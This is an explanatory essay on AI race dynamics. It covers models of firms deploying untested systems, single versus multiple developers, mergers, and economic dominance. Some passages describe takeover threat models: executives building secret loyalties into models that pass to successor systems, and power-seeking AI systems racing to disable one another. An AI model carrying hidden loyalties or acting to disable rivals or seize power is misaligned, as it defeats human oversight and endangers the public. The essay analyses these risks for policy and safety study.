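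Suppose two firms compete in a market where a safe system earns 100 per period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs 100 in liability, and each firm's system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Deploying without a test then loses 10 on average. If tests are perfect, the firms would earn the most in total if both tested first. But because they built their systems in similar ways, there is a 33% chance that both are safe. If the firm that deploys first then keeps 90% of the market instead of half, going first is worth about 13 on average, which is more than the 10 lost by deploying untested. Both firms therefore deploy without testing.

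If going first secured only 70% of the market, it would be worth 6.5, and neither firm would deploy early alone. But each would deploy early if its rival did, because two early entrants split the market and the expected loss, leaving each with a loss of only 5. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the fear of missing out, which can push both firms into a race they would rather avoid.

More similar technology makes a race more likely when tests are perfect, because both firms are more likely to have safe products and compete for the same market. If the first firm to deploy keeps 75% of the market, going first is worth about 8 in the example. It would be worth 11 if the two systems were always either both safe or both unsafe, which is enough to make both firms deploy early.

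Unreliable tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose the two systems are always safe or unsafe together, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. Tests catch an unsafe system three times in four, and the first firm to deploy gets 55% of the market. A firm that deploys alone can expect to earn 2, while a rival that waits to see what happens can expect 18. If both rely on tests, each can expect about 7. Neither firm wants to go first, although their combined expected earnings would be 20 if one did, compared with about 14 if both relied on tests.

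That delay costs the firms money but may still be good for the public. Choi and colleagues find that both firms should usually wait when an unsafe system would do great harm to society. But their model assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing its product. If the first failure were an irreversible catastrophe, waiting for a rival to fail first would protect no one.

A monopolist has no rival to beat or to learn from, but it can still deploy at the wrong time. In the model, it chooses the best time for society only if it is liable for the right share of the damage. For example, if consumers gain four times as much from a safe system as the firm earns, the firm should pay a fifth of the damage from an unsafe one. Consolidation can therefore remove the distortions caused by competition, but it does not solve the judgment-proof problem.

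### One developer with nobody behind it

A developer far enough ahead of everyone else would have more freedom to be careful. In Gan's model, a single lab would be as willing to delay as labs under a common rule. The lab could spend years on safety research without being overtaken, and it would bear all the risk that racing labs impose on each other. It would still ignore most of the risk to everyone else.

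A secure lead could also spare governments from having to weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of falling behind a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. It also predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, making it harder for the public to debate the risks. A developer with no rivals would have less reason for secrecy, although it might still want to hide its mistakes from the public.

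The developer gains these advantages only if it knows that its lead is secure. Even without pressure from competitors, the people running it may waste that lead by rushing, because they are overconfident or eager to see what their system can do.

### One mistake, or several chances to make one

Rivals make an industry more resilient to some kinds of mistakes but not others. If one developer's system starts giving dangerous medical advice, customers can switch to another while engineers fix it. A rival that used a different safety method may also be able to show what went wrong. A sole developer could set up competing teams inside the company, but the same leaders would decide whose criticism to act on.

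Having more developers is more dangerous if any one of them could cause a catastrophe that nobody survives. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing so. Three developers whose risks are independent would have a combined risk of about 14%, even if competition made none of them less careful. If they all use the same flawed safety method, their risks overlap, so the total is smaller, but they are also less likely to notice each other's mistakes.

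Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who wrote the earlier thought experiment about ten AI systems, tentatively think people would be safer among several superintelligent systems than under one. Even if most had bad aims, people could form a coalition with the friendly ones, much as small states gain influence through alliances. But they accept that long wars between the systems could kill people who had no part in them. If such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single system could be safer.

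### Who would control the only project?

A single developer might build a system that works exactly as intended and use it to take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, the usual need for many soldiers and officials to cooperate.

A head of state could, for example, order that military AI systems be built to obey him personally rather than the law. A company executive could have engineers build a secret loyalty into a model that the government later uses. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, that loyalty might pass from one generation to the next. People with exclusive access to the most capable systems could also use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or invent weapons.

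Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities. Both measures are harder with only one leading developer. An auditor might need an AI system as capable as the one it was inspecting, and only the developer would have one.

Having several developers doesn't necessarily make a coup less likely, because each of them could attempt one. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of attempting a coup, and a sole developer's attempt would succeed 60% of the time. The risk with one developer is then 3%. With five developers, the risk is about 2.5% if rivals reduce the success rate to 10%, but about 3.7% if they reduce it only to 15%. Rivals help only if they can detect an attempt and are strong enough to stop it.

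A successful takeover might also be permanent. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides or another country intervened. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make it technically possible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that enforce them, for millions of years. An AI police force wouldn't age or come to doubt its orders, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

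Even well-meaning rulers could do great harm this way. If a government had imposed the prevailing moral views of 1700 on the whole world forever, its leaders would have thought they were protecting civilisation, but slavery might never have ended.

Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic rather than a dictatorship. Such a republic could allow disagreement, hold elections and change its laws, while preventing wars and arms races that rival states can't easily prevent. But if it went wrong, no part of the world would be outside its reach. The main question for any singleton is therefore whether people could still correct or replace those in charge, and a promise from its founders wouldn't ensure that they could.

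### Should Western developers merge?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies couldn't protect their models from foreign spies or be trusted to control superintelligence. Later that year, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

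Merging the leading American companies would end the race between them. The merged project could pool its safety researchers and would have fewer sites to guard. It could also use its lead to slow down, which none of the separate companies can do now without losing its place to the others.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson leaned against merging the Western projects, mainly because a merger would concentrate so much power. The companies now check one another to some extent, and the government can regulate them from outside. With one project, the government might own the company it was supposed to regulate. Hadshar and Davidson were less sure about the effects on racing and security. A single project might move faster than the separate companies because it would have more computing power, and it could alarm China into starting a larger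 one. It might have better security, but foreign spies would also have a stronger reason to attack it.

A merger would also be hard to reverse. Once the researchers, chips and models were in one organisation, its leaders might be able to resist political efforts to break it up. Strong outside oversight of separate companies could provide some of the same safety benefits and still allow a merger later.

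Some proposals would put one project under the control of many states. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a looser idea, an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military uses of AI from civilian ones. Its contributors consider traditional arms control poorly suited to AGI. Shared ownership would make it harder for one state to seize the benefits, but members would have to agree on who could use the systems and what would happen if a member left and took the technology with it.

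### Would several powers stay several?

Keeping several developers or states in place may not be possible if a small lead grows into dominance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with two power-seeking AI systems. The system that arrives first tries to disable the other, which tries to prepare a defence. One system ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

Here the lag is how much later the second system arrives. If the lag is 60 days, and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence 3, the first system almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the chance that the first system wins is about 0.3%. How long the systems take to become powerful doesn't matter in this model as long as both take the same time.

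Much therefore depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. There is a 99% chance that the attacker's flaw is one the defender hasn't fixed. If the defender instead finds and fixes 99 of them, that chance falls to 1%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain ground as investment grows.

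They also expect more developers to mean shorter lags. If two developers finish a year apart and three more finish at even intervals between them, the longest gap falls from 12 months to 3. This is in tension with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result. Having fewer firms may make each of them more careful, but it could also give the first one longer to overpower the rest.

The model leaves out existing defences. States have armies, nuclear weapons and networks disconnected from the internet, so an attacking AI system would face more than another AI system that had just begun to prepare. The attacker would also have to want to attack and be willing to risk failure. The inequality helps show which quantities matter, but their values are unknown.

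A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models competition between two economic blocs that can differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower catches up by copying and investing.

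Suppose that each year copying closes 20% of the gap between the leader's income and a follower's, measured on a logarithmic scale, but the leader's advantages reopen 10%. The gap shrinks by 10% a year, so the lead is temporary. If the leader's advantages reopen 30% instead, the gap grows by 10% a year. An income lead of 20% would then reach about 60% after ten years and 100-fold after 34. Much of the danger comes in the later years, when the gap is too large for the follower to close.

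Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, and the leader gained lasting dominance in some but not in others. AI that rapidly improves itself can produce this dominance, but so can ordinary reinvestment and learning from use. The follower has a better chance of preventing it by acting while the gap is small. Once an AI system's self-improvement is widening the gap, intervention generally has little effect.

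The simulations can't show how likely lasting dominance is, because Sytsma chose wide ranges for numbers that nobody knows. He also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that both blocs keep it under control. A much richer bloc wouldn't necessarily try to rule the poorer one, but the poorer one would have to rely on its restraint.

Other trends could increase the number of powerful states. Chatham House expects military spending and fear of depending on the United States or China to help other countries build their own AI industries. A fall in AI company valuations could also shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones. These trends would spread AI more widely but wouldn't necessarily create new competitors at the frontier, where costs are highest. Chatham House describes its projections as speculative.

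### The danger on the way to dominance

Even if a single dominant power were safe, trying to become one might be dangerous. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that China could respond to a US bid for dominance by obstructing it or making a bid of its own. If China thought the United States was about to succeed, it might even attack first.

A bid for dominance can therefore be worthwhile if rivals do nothing but not if they respond. Suppose a state values dominance at 100, the present balance of power at 40, and a war or AI catastrophe at −100. If nobody responds, its bid has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of catastrophe, for an average value of 60. If a rival responds, the chances become 50% each and the average falls to zero. The bid is better than keeping the present balance only if the chance of a response is below one in three.

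Supporters of racing reply that restraint would be no safer. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable near superintelligence, because a state that broke it could quickly gain a decisive lead. A game model from RAND also suggests that states' incentives will continue to favour faster development, even with great-power war included among the risks.

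*Against racing to AGI* disputes that racing is always a state's best choice. Racing makes rivals more likely to race, gives safety researchers less time, and could make nuclear war more likely. If each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too, both could do so once they trusted each other. A public bid for dominance would destroy that trust. The argument is strongest if leaders think AI is hard to control. A leader who thinks AI is easy to control and that the winner takes everything would still be tempted to race.

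An existing lead alarms rivals less than a sudden attempt to make it permanent, but rivals may not be able to tell which they are facing. Sytsma's result makes this worse, because followers have the best chance of stopping a leader if they act early, when they know least about its plans. A leader could reassure them by sharing some of AI's benefits or letting inspectors verify limits on its projects, but either would require it to give up some of the dominance it was trying to achieve.

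The table compares unrestrained rivalry among developers or states, coordination under an enforceable rule, and dominance by a single developer or state. The entries are judgments based on the arguments above, not measurements.

| | Rivalry | Coordination | Dominance | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race pressure** | High, and usually higher with more developers | Low if the rule covers everyone near the frontier | Low once the lead is secure, but high on the way there | How much developers and states value being first |
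| **Loss of control** | Several could fail, and each has little time for safety | Several could still fail, but with more time to prevent it | Only one could fail, and it has the most time if it chooses to use it | How hard advanced AI is to control |
| **Concentration of power** | Lowest while rivals can check each other | Moderate, since whoever enforces the rule gains power | Highest | Whether outsiders could detect and stop a takeover |
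| **War** | Possible when power shifts or automated systems misfire | Less likely, unless one state suspects another of cheating | Unlikely afterwards, but a serious risk just before | How rivals would respond to a bid for dominance |
| **Recovery from error** | Good if the error is survivable | Good if members can revise the rule | Poor unless people can correct or replace the leaders | Whether the first serious failure would be survivable |
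| **Stability** | Lasts only if followers can catch up | Lasts only if members can verify compliance | Could last indefinitely | Whether leads in AI tend to grow or shrink |
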